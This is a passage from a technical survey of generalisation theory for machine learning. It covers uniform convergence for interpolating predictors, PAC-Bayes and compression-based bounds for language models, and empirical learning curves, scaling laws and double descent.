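to the true risk, which brings the total to α²σ². An exact fit that is 10% longer than the shortest one has a true risk of at most 1.21σ² in the limit. Without the condition on the training loss the deviation is infinite, and without the condition on length an exact fit can be arbitrarily bad.

The constant in such a bound has to be exactly 1. The training loss is zero and the true risk is σ², so a bound of 2σ² on the generalisation gap would not show that the learner succeeds. Zhou and colleagues note that the earlier theorem of Srebro, Sridharan and Tewari for smooth losses has the right form but includes a factor of 200,000 ln³ n.

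Fitting noisy targets exactly is harmless only if p is much larger than n. With Gaussian inputs, even the exact fit with the lowest true risk, which can be found only by knowing the distribution, has an expected true risk of σ²(p − 1)/(p − 1 − n). This is about 2σ² at p = 2n and 1.01σ² at p = 100n.

Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, extended the result to linear regression with Gaussian inputs of any covariance. Let T be the total variance of the inputs. With high probability, every exact fit of length at most B, where B is at least the length of the true weight vector w*, has a true risk of at most

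(1 + a correction of order n^(−1/4)) × B²T/n.

The shortest exact fit has a length of about ‖w*‖ + σ√(n/T) if the variance is spread over many more than n directions. A few directions may have large variance, as long as their number is small compared with n. Inserting this length for B gives a true risk of about (σ + ‖w*‖√(T/n))², which tends to σ² if ‖w*‖²T/n tends to zero. The length grows as √n here too, but this growth cancels the n in the denominator, so the bound correctly levels off at σ². The bounds for Nagarajan and Kolter's networks would also have stayed level if the norms in them had grown only as √n, but the norms grew as n^1.18 or faster.

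The theorem requires Gaussian inputs and a linear model. Koehler and colleagues have not proved it for other distributions, although they see no reason why the result should hold only for Gaussian data. The constant in their general theorem is at most 66, so at δ = 0.05 the theorem begins to apply at roughly 13,000 samples, and its correction falls to 10% at about 1.3 million.

### A simpler stand-in for the trained predictor

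In the linear classifier with flipped noise, setting all the noise weights to zero leaves a classifier with a single weight. Uniform convergence applies easily to this simplified classifier. Nagarajan and Kolter object that a bound for it does not explain why the original classifier generalises, and their theorem shows that no two-sided bound can be extended from the simplified classifier to the original.

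Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy responded in 2020 with a two-step method. As Koehler and colleagues describe it, the method applies uniform convergence to a stand-in, called a surrogate predictor, and separately shows that the trained predictor's true risk is close to the surrogate's. For the flipped-noise example, the second step amounts to the calculation above, in which fresh noise contributes about 1 and the signal 4. The method recovers the known result that the exact fit with the smallest norm succeeds in Gaussian regression. However, it needs a problem-specific proof that the two risks are close, and it does not predict how well other exact fits of small norm do. Valle-Pérez and Louis noted in 2020 that nobody had yet applied it to deep networks.

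### Size and location

Ebtekar and colleagues raise a different objection to norm-based explanations. Adding one fixed function to every predictor in a class leaves its Rademacher complexity unchanged, because the function's average product with random signs is zero. One can therefore move the centre of a linear class to any weight vector without changing the bound, which depends on the radius of the set of weights and not on its distance from the origin. The bound can be used to work out how small a class must be, but not which small class contains a good predictor.

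Measuring distance from a point other than the starting weights does not help in the MNIST experiments. Nagarajan and Kolter trained networks on two independent samples from the same starting weights and measured the distance between the two trained networks. That distance is a lower limit on the diameter of the region that SGD reaches, and it grew with training-set size about as fast as the distance from the starting weights. Yet every network on the straight line between the two trained networks had the same test error as they did.

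Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, argue that many recent explanations of why neural networks generalise assume what they need to prove. These explanations hold that training prefers the simplest network that fits the data, and that simple networks generalise. Classical theory links generalisation to the size of a class, but no comparable theorem links it to the simplicity of a single network, such as a low norm. Koehler and colleagues' result partly answers this for Gaussian regression, but only if the true weight vector is short enough, which is an assumption about the data that a low norm in the fitted weights cannot guarantee.

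Ebtekar and colleagues look to universal induction for a general assumption. Universal induction predicts with a weighted mixture of all possible computer programs, giving short programs more weight. Up to a constant, its total logarithmic loss exceeds that of any rival by at most the information about the data that the rival's code contains beyond the learner's background knowledge. This mixture cannot be computed, and the theorem does not hold for the 0–1 loss, so it gives no error bound for a particular network trained on n examples. They consider it unclear whether uniform convergence applies to practical networks, but they count non-vacuous bounds, including some for language models, among the encouraging signs.

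### A PAC-Bayes bound that follows the learning curve

The union bound with unequal weights uses a weight chosen for each predictor before the data are seen. PAC-Bayes bounds extend this idea to a continuum of predictors. One fixes a probability distribution over predictors in advance, called the prior, and uses the data to choose another, called the posterior. The bound limits the error of predictors drawn from the posterior, and it increases as the posterior differs more from the prior.

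Valle-Pérez and Louis use the prior that a network's random initial weights imply over yes/no classifiers, and their posterior is this prior restricted to classifiers with zero training loss. Let P be the prior probability of drawing a classifier that labels the whole sample correctly. A classifier with true risk above ε does so with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, so the expected prior probability of all such classifiers that survive the sample is also at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. By Markov's inequality, it exceeds (1 − ε)ⁿ/δ with probability at most δ. Dividing by P gives the posterior probability of drawing a bad classifier. If this may be at most δ′, solving for ε gives the bound, apart from a term ln n that allows ε to depend on the sample:

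−ln(1 − ε) < ( ln(1/P) + ln n + ln(1/δ) + ln(1/δ′) ) / (n − 1).

If n = 10,000, P = e^(−1,000) and both failure probabilities are 0.05, the error is below 9.7%. If the prior made all labellings of the sample equally likely, P would be 2^(−10,000) and the bound would be 50.1%, no better than guessing. This bound depends on the labels through P, unlike the class-wide bounds. In experiments, it rose as Valle-Pérez and Louis replaced more of the labels with random ones.

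The bound follows the learning curve because P is a product. It equals the probability of predicting the first label correctly, times that of predicting the second label after seeing the first, and so on. If the error after i examples is small, each factor contributes about that error to ln(1/P). For an error of b/i^α with α between 0 and 1, the sum over n examples is about b n^(1−α)/(1 − α), and dividing by n gives

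b n^(−α) / (1 − α).

The bound therefore falls with the same exponent as the error but is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − α), which is 2 for α = 0.5. This factor assumes that the probability of error does not vary too much between inputs and samples. If it varies more, the factor is larger, but the exponent stays the same as long as no single label has a probability of error close to 1.

Valle-Pérez and Louis tested the prediction on 19 network architectures and five image datasets, each reduced to two classes, training every network to zero training error. The measured exponents depended mainly on the dataset, in line with the power laws others found in test error. The bound's exponents correlated well with the measured ones, though their absolute values differed somewhat. Fully connected networks had noticeably different exponents from the other architectures, and the bound reproduced this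 difference. On CIFAR-10 with a batch size of 32, the test error did not follow a clean power law, so its exponent is less meaningful.

These tests support using the bound to predict error more than they support it as a guarantee. The theorem covers classifiers drawn at random from the posterior, but the experiments used networks trained with Adam, a variant of SGD. To compute P, Valle-Pérez and Louis treated each network as infinitely wide and used a further approximation, which they suspect distorted the exponents. The resulting bound cannot reflect the effect of width or of the training algorithm, which had changed the norm-based bounds a hundredfold.

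The bound avoids Nagarajan and Kolter's counterexample because it covers only this one posterior, whereas standard PAC-Bayes bounds cover every posterior at once. But computing P requires the labelled sample, and the amount of computation grows as n³, which limits the method to about 100,000 examples. The method shows how the error has fallen up to that size, and using it for larger samples requires assuming that the same power law continues.

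## Numerical guarantees for language models

The bound of Valle-Pérez and Louis takes too much computation to evaluate for language models, which train on billions or trillions of tokens (words and word fragments). Guarantees for these models instead use a prior that is much easier to evaluate, based on the size of the file that stores the trained model.

### From file size to a bound

For losses in an interval of width W, the union bound with unequal weights π(f) gains a factor of W. With probability at least 1 − δ, every f in a countable class satisfies

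L(f) ≤ Lₙ(f) + W √( (ln(1/π(f)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

Any compression format supplies such weights. If no valid file is the beginning of another, the weights 2^(−C) for files of C bits add up to at most 1. Ordinary files lack this property, but a short header stating the file's length restores it, and the complexity term becomes

ln(1/π(f)) ≤ C ln 2 + 2 ln C.

The bound holds for any training algorithm, as long as the format is chosen before seeing the data. For a loss between 0 and 1, keeping the added term below 0.1 takes about 35 samples per bit.

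*PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) applies this idea to image networks and argues that compression alone explains many of their generalisation properties. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, object that a tight bound may reflect the compression scheme more than the original network. They also found that the complexity term for image networks stays almost flat as n grows, while test error falls.

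For text, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. It is measured in bits if the logarithm is base 2 and in nats, of about 1.44 bits each, if it is natural. Uniform guessing over a vocabulary of V tokens has a loss of log₂ V, or 15.62 bits for OpenAI's GPT-2, and any bound above this is vacuous. The loss has no upper limit, because a model may give the actual token a probability near zero. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, therefore replace each probability q with (1 − α)q + α/V, which they call prediction smoothing. With α = 0.01 and GPT-2's vocabulary, the smoothed loss has a range W of about 22 bits, and smoothing adds at most 0.015 bits to the loss on any token.

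### Documents and tokens

The formula requires independent samples. Tokens within a document depend on one another, so Lotfi and colleagues treat each document as one sample and use its average loss per token. Documents are closer to independent, but a modern model has far more parameters than there are documents, so the compressed file has to be tiny. Lotfi and colleagues trained GPT-2 models in which a short vector of numbers determines every change from the random starting weights, so the file needs to store only this vector and a random seed.

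Their best bound for fixed-length chunks of text was 12.09 bits per token, compared with 65.37 for the uncompressed model. The guarantee covers new chunks drawn from the same finite dataset, not new text. Compression also made the model write ungrammatical text.

Counting tokens instead makes the sample far larger. The OpenWebText dataset, for example, contains about 9 billion. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, handle the dependence by revealing the text one token at a time. Given the tokens so far, a fixed model's loss on the next token has some expected value. The difference between the actual loss and this expected value averages zero, whatever came before. A running total of such differences is a martingale, and Azuma's inequality extends Hoeffding's to martingales. The bound keeps its form with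 n as the number of tokens, but the quantity on its left-hand side becomes the token-level risk,

(1/n) × the sum over k of E[ loss on token k, given the tokens before k ].

### What token-level risk measures

Token-level risk is the model's loss averaged over next tokens redrawn from the true distribution, with every context in the training text kept fixed. If the text contains "She left the keys on the" followed by "table", a redraw may give "shelf" or "counter", and a model that had only memorised "table" would have a high loss. In the middle of a famous quotation, however, the redrawn token is almost always the same, so memorising it lowers both the training loss and the token-level risk. The bound does not cover contexts absent from the training text, such as a new question from a user.

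Lotfi and colleagues argue that token-level risk is still informative because many contexts allow several continuations. Using Meta's LLaMA2-7B as a stand-in for the true distribution, they found high uncertainty about the next token, especially at the start of a sentence. They also estimated the token-level risk of GPT-2 models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters and found a 97.9% correlation with the models' accuracy on other datasets. This is weak evidence because there are few models and they all improve with size.

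The following bounds are for publicly available models that were compressed after training by quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. The top-1 error is the proportion of tokens for which the model's most probable prediction is wrong.

| Model | Tokens in the sample | Bound, bits per token | Random guessing | Bound on top-1 error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 9 billion | 7.61 | 15.62 | 74.8% |
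| GPT-2, 774 million | 9 billion | 10.47 | 15.62 | 89.5% |
| LLaMA2, 7 billion | 1.2 trillion | 4.28 | 14.97 | 47.5% |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion | 1.2 trillion | 6.39 | 14.97 | 58.3% |

The larger model has the worse bound on each dataset. At two bits per weight, the complexity term adds about 6 percentage points to the top-1 error of the 7-billion-parameter model and about 20 points to that of the 70-billion-parameter model. This difference outweighs the larger model's better fit.

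The bounds reflect more than word frequencies. The best bound for a Markov chain, which predicts each token from a fixed number of preceding ones, was 10.5 bits on the GPT-2 data. Longer chains had worse bounds because they have to store more statistics.

### A bound that uses the variation of the loss

Azuma's inequality allows the loss on every token to vary over the whole width W, although it usually varies much less. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) uses a martingale inequality that depends on the loss's actual variation, much as Bernstein's inequality does in the proof of the fast rates. The true expected loss on each token is unknown, so the paper replaces it with the expected loss under the model's own probabilities, which is computable.

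Let c be the complexity per token. For a model with p parameters stored at b bits each and trained on n tokens, it is

c = (p/n) × b ln 2,

plus a negligible term for δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the token-level risk of a smoothed and quantised version of the model is at most

training loss of the original model + c ln V + s√c + √(2c) + quantisation gap,

where s measures how far the loss varies around the model's own expectation. The quantisation gap is the increase in training loss from rounding the weights.

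Finzi and colleagues work through a typical case with a vocabulary of 50,000, three bits per parameter and one parameter per 20 tokens. Here c is about 0.104, which they round up to 1/9.

| Term | Source | Nats per token | Effect of scale at fixed b |
|---|---|---|---|
| c ln V | largest possible losses | 1.2 | none |
| s√c | variation of the loss | 0.03 | shrinks |
| √(2c) | smoothing | 0.5 | none |
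| Quantisation gap | rounding the weights | 0.1 | shrinks |

The terms add up to about 1.8 nats. Adding the training loss of about 2 nats gives a guaranteed loss of 3.8 nats, compared with 10.8 for random guessing. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to a uniform choice among about 7 tokens, and a loss of 3.8 nats to a uniform choice among about 45. The guarantee is far from vacuous, but it is not tight either, because the observed gap between training and test loss is very small in models that see their training text about once. With the same c, the complexity term from Azuma's inequality alone would be about 2.5 nats, even if W were only ln V.

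Finzi and colleagues tested the theory on the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and have public checkpoints and training data. They chose checkpoints with about 20 training tokens per parameter, quantised them to four bits and estimated the losses on 10,000 sampled tokens. They left out the 12-billion-parameter model because it did not quantise properly, and they interpolated the values for the two smallest models. The bound on the loss and the training loss both fell as the models grew.

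### Why the bound tightens with scale

To get the lowest loss for a given computing budget, developers follow the compute-optimal scaling law and increase parameters and tokens in roughly equal proportion. This keeps the ratio p/n fixed, and therefore the two largest terms of the bound. At the four bits used for Pythia, c ln V is about 1.5 nats and √(2c) is about 0.5 at every model size.

The bound tightens because the other terms shrink. Finzi and colleagues fitted s as 0.27 + 8337 p^(−0.54), where p is the number of parameters. This gives 0.67 for 100 million parameters, 0.39 for a billion and 0.30 for ten billion, so the term s√c falls from about 0.25 nats to 0.14 and then 0.11. The quantisation gap also falls, since rounding does less damage to larger models. These gains amount to a fraction of a nat.

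A larger gain would require a smaller c, which could happen if larger models needed fewer bits per parameter. The researchers also give an argument that does not count parameters. Suppose two people have identical untrained models. The first sends the second the training text one token at a time, coding each token with the model as trained on the tokens before it, and both update their copies in the same way. At the end, the second person has both the text and the trained model. The length of the message is the sum of the losses during training. Coding the text with the final model alone would take a message of length n times the final loss, and the difference between the two lengths estimates how much information the trained model contains.

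If the loss approaches its limit as n^(−β), this difference grows as n^(1−β), so c falls as n^(−β). With β = 0.37, which Finzi and colleagues take from a fit of the scaling law, a tenfold increase in both tokens and parameters reduces c by 57%. The smoothing term √(2c) falls only as n^(−0.185), so it eventually dominates, and halving the gap then takes about 42 times as much data. Finzi and colleagues suspect that a better treatment of the unbounded loss would remove this term, which would cut the factor from 42 to about 6.5.

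For the Pythia models, this estimate of c is worse than counting parameters, and the fitted curves cross only at about 20 billion parameters. The difference in message lengths is not a strict upper limit on the model's information, so the resulting curve is a prediction rather than a guarantee. Finzi and colleagues add that the argument infers low complexity from the shape of the training curve without explaining that shape.

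### Fine-tuned models and prompts

A bound for a fine-tuned model can treat the pretrained model as fixed, so that the complexity term covers only the update. This requires that the pretraining data not contain the fine-tuning examples, which is hard to check for public datasets.

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, apply this to a training method that rewards a model when a program confirms its answer. They start from Qwen3.5-4B, which has about four billion parameters, and train a large update without regard to its size. They then train a student to imitate the result using only 3,984 adjustable numbers, and round each of these to one of five levels. They tried ten numbers of levels, and recording their choice adds four bits to the file. Answers are random even for a fixed prompt, so they draw the random numbers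 for sampling in advance. Each answer is then a fixed function of the prompt, the random numbers and the model, so the union bound applies.

The sample size n is the number of training prompts. The researchers measured the student's accuracy on 4,096 sampled prompts with 64 answers each. At δ = 0.05, their theorem subtracts

√( ln 60 / 8192 ) + 1.125 √( (C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln 60) / (2n) )

from that accuracy. The first term, 2.2 percentage points, covers the use of only 4,096 prompts.

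| Task | Training prompts | Compressed update, bits | Subtracted from accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 |

These figures match the 6–11% gap that Zhu and colleagues report between the bound and the student's accuracy. That gap is the penalty in the theorem, not a comparison with fresh test data. The bounds still exceed the base model's accuracy by 9–51%, so the student is very likely better than the base model on new prompts from the same distribution. The student kept 84–97% of the larger model's accuracy, but the guarantee covers only the student.

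With a few hundred examples, even a one-kilobyte description of a model is too long to give a useful bound, but a prompt is much shorter. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, optimise a prompt for Gemini 2.0 Flash without changing the model. The prior weight of a prompt is the probability that a language model gives to its text. An "informative" prior conditions the language model on a description of the prompt's purpose, and an "optimised" prior conditions it on an introduction fitted to earlier successful prompts. The task was to detect hate speech, with 150–300 examples and δ = 0.1.

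| How they chose the prompt | Prior | Training error | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | empty | 0.200 | 0.145 | 1.977 |
| Optimised for accuracy | informative | 0.087 | 0.141 | 1.630 |
| Optimised for the bound | empty | 0.133 | 0.149 | 0.882 |
| Optimised for the bound | informative | 0.131 | 0.112 | 0.468 |
| Optimised for the bound | optimised | 0.133 | 0.104 | 0.695 |

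The prompt "Is this hate speech?" has the best bound, 0.468, and a prior probability of about 1 in 36 million. Even this bound is barely better than a coin toss and about four times the test error. The prompt optimised for accuracy is a long sentence with a probability of about 10^(−36), and its bound is vacuous despite the lowest training error. Part of the variation arises because the search algorithm tested prompts on different numbers of examples. The confidence intervals of all the test errors overlap, so the experiment does not establish that optimising the bound gives better prompts. The bound in the last row is valid only if the earlier run that shaped the prior used separate examples.

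### Which model the guarantee covers

Most of these guarantees apply to a smoothed, quantised or retrained version of the model, and other PAC-Bayes bounds apply to predictors drawn at random. A bound on the altered version may not hold for the original.

Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, measure how often a model and its compressed surrogate disagree. The model's true error is at most the surrogate's true error plus the probability of disagreement, which can be estimated on new, unlabelled examples. For an image network with a test error of 0.5% on handwritten digits, this method gives a bound of 3.45%. On the harder CIFAR-10 images, the test error is 5.84% and the bound is 35.06%.

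They also applied the method to two language models that classify product reviews as positive or negative, using a loss that cannot exceed 0.18. DistilBERT had a test loss of 0.012 and a bound of 0.059, while GPT-2 had a test loss of 0.010 and a bound of 0.152. In these experiments the surrogate also trained on the unlabelled examples, so its file size counts twice in the bound. The surrogate therefore has to be so small that it imitates GPT-2 poorly.

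Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, avoid a surrogate. They divide the input space into 200 regions and add a term to the training error that depends only on how many training images fall into each region. For 30 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, the best partition gives bounds of about 30–46%, compared with test errors of 12–30%. The added term is about 26.5 percentage points for every network. But the Inception network of Zhang and colleagues fitted 95.2% of random ImageNet labels, so the formula would give it a bound of about 31%, while its true error on random labels is 99.9%. The theorem therefore cannot hold for every model trained on the same images, although Than and Phan state it in that form.

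In *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) leave the weights unchanged and count the internal features that a model uses, identified by an auxiliary network called a sparse autoencoder. With 200,000 samples, their bound on the loss is 14.84 bits for GPT-2, where guessing gives 15.62, and 13.60 bits for Google's Gemma-2B, where guessing gives 17.97. Both the model and the autoencoder are fixed before the evaluation on held-out text, so Hoeffding's inequality applies directly. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal accept that Hoeffding's inequality would give a tighter bound, but prefer their own because it links generalisation to the model's internal structure. With W = 22 bits and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality adds only about 0.06 bits to the loss measured on the same samples.

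## Measured learning curves

Most numerical guarantees bound the loss at a single training-set size. Anyone with enough held-out examples can measure a whole learning curve, because the average loss on them estimates the true risk without any theory about the model.

### From training runs to an exponent

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, shuffled a training set and cut it into subsets of 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on, spanning two to three orders of magnitude. They evaluated every model on one validation set that shared no examples with the subsets. For each subset, they searched again for the best model size, and usually for the best learning rate and batch size. If the subsets are nested, so that each contains the smaller ones, the learning curve is smoother, but its points are not independent.

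Retuning matters because the best settings depend on n. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) warns that reusing settings tuned only once makes the curve worse than it needs to be. It also matters to repeat the measurement on different training sets, because any one set may be unrepresentative. *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks* (Hoiem, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) models the variance of a measured error as a constant, due to random initialisation and optimisation, plus a term proportional to 1/n, due to the choice of examples. Repeating a run with new seeds on the same subset measures only the constant part.

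The usual next step is to fit the formula

test error = c + B n^(−b),

where the floor c is the error that would remain with unlimited data. On logarithmic axes, the error minus c is a straight line with slope −b, so a wrong floor gives a wrong exponent. Suppose the true curve is 0.05 + n^(−1/2), and somebody measures it at 100 and 10,000 samples, where the error is 0.15 and 0.06. The fitted exponent then depends on the floor they assume.

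| Assumed floor | Fitted exponent b | Predicted error at a million samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.024 |
| 0.045 | 0.42 | 0.047 |
| 0.05 (correct) | 0.50 | 0.051 |
| 0.055 | 0.64 | 0.055 |

Measuring at more training-set sizes helps, but the error floor is still hard to estimate when the measured error is far above it. Hoiem and colleagues repeatedly fitted the formula to resampled errors of one image network at four sizes. The fitted error at the largest size was stable, but the estimated floor varied widely. Their method slightly favours exponents near 1/2, so their fits are weak evidence for that value.

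The problem affects published exponents. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) fits a curve with a floor and finds that the loss above the floor falls with computing power at an exponent of about 0.1, twice the value Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 with a formula that has no floor. *Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation* (2026), on models of particle collisions, reports a data exponent of 0.74 for the loss above a floor of 7.195 nats, but notes that a single point dominates the fit.

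### Exponents by domain

The table gives the exponents that Hestness and colleagues found by fitting curves without a floor to the results of the best model at each size. The last column follows from the exponent, since halving B n^(−b) takes 2^(1/b) times as much data.

| Task | Measure | Exponent b | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification (ImageNet) | correct label not in top five guesses | 0.488 | 4 times |
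| Image classification (ImageNet) | first guess wrong | 0.309 | 9 times |
| Speech recognition | character error | 0.299 | 10 times |
| Translation | error per token | 0.128 | about 220 times |
| Language model, characters | log loss | 0.094 | about 1,600 times |
| Language model, words | log loss | 0.066 | about 39,000 times |

Changing the architecture or the optimiser shifted a curve up or down but hardly changed its slope. The curves were straight only over a middle range of training-set sizes. With fewer than about 25 images per class, the ImageNet models did little better than guessing, and a speech model with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving after about 170 hours of audio.

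Only the exponent in the first row is close to the slow rate's 1/2, and none is close to the fast rate's 1. The fits leave out a floor for irreducible loss, which explains part of the difference, especially for language, where even a perfect model cannot predict the next word with certainty. If two thirds of the loss were irreducible, a true exponent of 0.2 would look like 0.067. Increasing the model's size along with the training set also affects the exponents. When Hestness and colleagues kept the size of their translation models fixed and included a floor, the exponent rose from 0.128 to 0.360 for the smaller model and 0.300 for the larger.

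These small exponents are consistent with the theorems. The excess risk of ERM over a fixed class of finite VC dimension must eventually fall at least as fast as 1/√n. A slower curve can mean that the class is growing, that n is still small relative to the VC dimension, or that training does not find the minimiser.

Viering and Loog consider the power law only a good candidate for deep networks, because the studies they reviewed did not test it against other formulas. For decision trees, they cite a study of 121 datasets in which at least one formula fitted 86 of the learning curves well. An exponential with a floor was best for 64 of these and a power law for 13. The later paper *Neural Scaling Laws for Deep Regression* (2025) reports power laws for three architectures between 224 and 114,688 samples. *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (2026) also reports them for networks that approximate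 calculations in particle physics, with a visible plateau only for the smallest network.

### The compute-optimal law for language models

Developers of language models choose both the number of parameters p and the number of training tokens n. Hoffmann and colleagues modelled the test loss R of such a model in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) as

R = E + A/p^a + B/n^b.

E is the irreducible loss, A/p^a the cost of a finite model and B/n^b the cost of finite data. Training takes about 6pn arithmetic operations, so a fixed computing budget fixes the product pn. Minimising R under this constraint gives

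a × A/p^a = b × B/n^b,

so the two costs stay in a constant ratio as the budget grows. If a and b are equal, p and n should both grow as the square root of the budget, with a constant number of tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) calculates that the familiar ratio of 20 corresponds to B ≈ 2.85A at an exponent of 0.35.

The exponents are less certain than they appear in the formula. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found that the original fit was wrong because the optimiser had stopped too early, and that rounding the published constants biased the predictions further. The reported confidence intervals would have required more than 600,000 experiments, but Hoffmann and colleagues probably ran fewer than 500. The second row of the table uses values from *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), and the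 third uses a fit to educational web text from *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026).

| Fit | Size exponent a | Data exponent b | Data needed to halve B/n^b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2022 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 12 times |
| Later fit to the same runs | 0.35 | 0.37 | 7 times |
| Educational web text, 2026 | 0.205 | 0.236 | 19 times |

Part of the uncertainty comes from the choice of runs, because a fit can barely separate the effects of p and n if they always grow in proportion. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports values of 4.26 million and 239 for A from two sets of runs on the same text.

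The sum is also an approximation, because it implies that the benefit of extra data does not depend on model size. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) estimated the interaction from 404 training runs and found that increasing p and n together lowers the loss by more than the sum predicts. They raise A/p^a + B/n^b to a power k before adding E, so the data exponent for a very large model becomes kb. On their own grid of runs, this reduced the average error in predicting much larger runs from 5.2% to 0.7%, but on the grid of 404 runs it reduced the error only from 2.5% to 2.3%.

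### Why the data exponent is not a gap rate

The exponent b describes how the data term of the test loss shrinks as the training set grows. With the constants published in 2022 (E = 1.69, A = 406.4 and B = 410.7), a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens has a predicted loss of about 1.94 nats. The model-size term accounts for 0.08 of this and the data term for 0.16. Doubling the data lowers the total predicted loss by only 1.5%.

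None of these terms is the generalisation gap. E and A/p^a raise both the training loss and the test loss, so they largely cancel in the difference. The data term is an excess risk, which measures how much worse the model is than one of the same size trained on unlimited data. Language models usually train on each token about once, so the training loss on a batch, measured before the update, is a loss on fresh text. It is therefore close to the test loss, although the data term is 0.16 nats. In such training, n also sets the amount of optimisation, so some of the data term may come from unfinished training. The hypothesis class also changes, because developers increase p along with n.

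When a network fits every training label, its generalisation gap equals its test error. The MNIST networks of Nagarajan and Kolter came close to fitting every label, so their measured test error, of order n^(−0.43), also gives the rate for their gap.

Between these extremes, one needs both losses at each n. Viering and Loog name the training loss as a quantity that deserves more study and suggest that the gap may behave more regularly than either loss alone. They also cite a theoretical result by Amari and Murata. For a model with p parameters that can represent the true distribution, maximum likelihood (ERM with the log loss) has, for large n, an expected

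- training loss of H − p/(2n), and
- true risk of H + p/(2n),

where H is the lowest possible loss. With 1,000 parameters and 100,000 samples, the training loss is 0.005 nats too low and the true risk 0.005 nats above its minimum. The gap is therefore twice the excess risk, as in the least-squares example, and both fall as 1/n.

For networks that train for many epochs, the gap also depends on when it is measured. *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) trains until both losses level off, which takes about 30,000 epochs on synthetic data and 100 on MNIST, and then averages the gap over the last 100 or 50 epochs.

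### A peak where the model just fits the data

More data can also make a predictor worse. Take the earlier least-squares problem with p = 100 weights and noise variance 1, and let the inputs be independent standard Gaussians and the true weight vector have squared length 10. For n > p + 1 the excess risk is p/(n − p − 1). For n < p − 1 many weight vectors fit the data exactly, and if the learner picks the shortest, the expected excess risk is

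10 (1 − n/p) + n/(p − n − 1).

The first term comes from directions that the sample does not cover, and the second from noise.

| Samples | Expected training loss | Expected true risk |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 9.3 |
| 70 | 0 | 6.4 |
| 90 | 0 | 12.0 |
| 98 | 0 | 99 |
| 102 | 0.02 | 101 |
| 110 | 0.09 | 12.1 |
| 120 | 0.17 | 6.3 |
| 200 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 1.1 |

With 99 to 101 samples, the expected true risk is infinite. A learner with 70 samples needs about 50 more before its expected true risk falls below its value at 70.

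The peak comes from directions in which the training inputs barely vary. Least squares divides the noise in the targets by this small variation, so its estimate of the weight in such a direction can be far off. New inputs vary normally in that direction, so the error carries over fully to predictions. At 1,000 samples, the standard deviation of the training inputs in their least varied direction is about 0.68 of its true value. At 120 it is about 0.09, and near 100 it is almost zero. With far fewer samples than weights, the inputs again vary substantially in each direction they span, and the minimum-norm fit puts no weight on the other directions.

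Viering and Loog trace the first observation of this peak to 1989, in a linear classifier trained by least squares. For deep networks, researchers call it sample-wise double descent. A penalty on the squared length of the weights limits the division by small numbers. The best penalty removes the peak when the inputs have equal variance in all directions, but the result is sensitive to the choice of penalty.

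### How common irregular curves are

For *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) measured the learning curves of 28 algorithms on 265 classification datasets. They trained each algorithm 25 times at each training-set size, with sizes about 9% apart, and counted a curve as irregular only if a statistical test corrected for multiple comparisons confirmed it. On 72 carefully selected datasets with unscaled inputs, 14.3% of the curves were irregular. The error rose significantly somewhere in 11.1% of all curves, and in 7.1% it was higher at the largest size than at an earlier one, which they call dipping. The 10.3% of curves that were not convex include some of those where the error rose.

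Peaks appeared in 4.4% of the curves, below the test's worst-case false-alarm rate of 5%, but they were concentrated in algorithms where theory predicts them. Linear discriminant analysis, a close relative of the 1989 classifier, peaked where n was about equal to the number of inputs.

| Algorithm | Share of irregular curves |
|---|---|
| Support vector machine with a sigmoid kernel | 58.1% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 37.7% |
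| Small neural network | 27.9% |
| Logistic regression | 5.3% |
| Random forest | 3.0% |
| Decision tree | 1.5% |

Rescaling the inputs rarely helped, though standardising them largely fixed the neural network's curves. Yan and colleagues used default settings throughout, so tuning at every size might remove some of the irregularities. The irregular curves are also hard to extrapolate. When a power law with a floor was used, the geometric mean of the squared error was more than ten times larger on curves that rise than on other curves.

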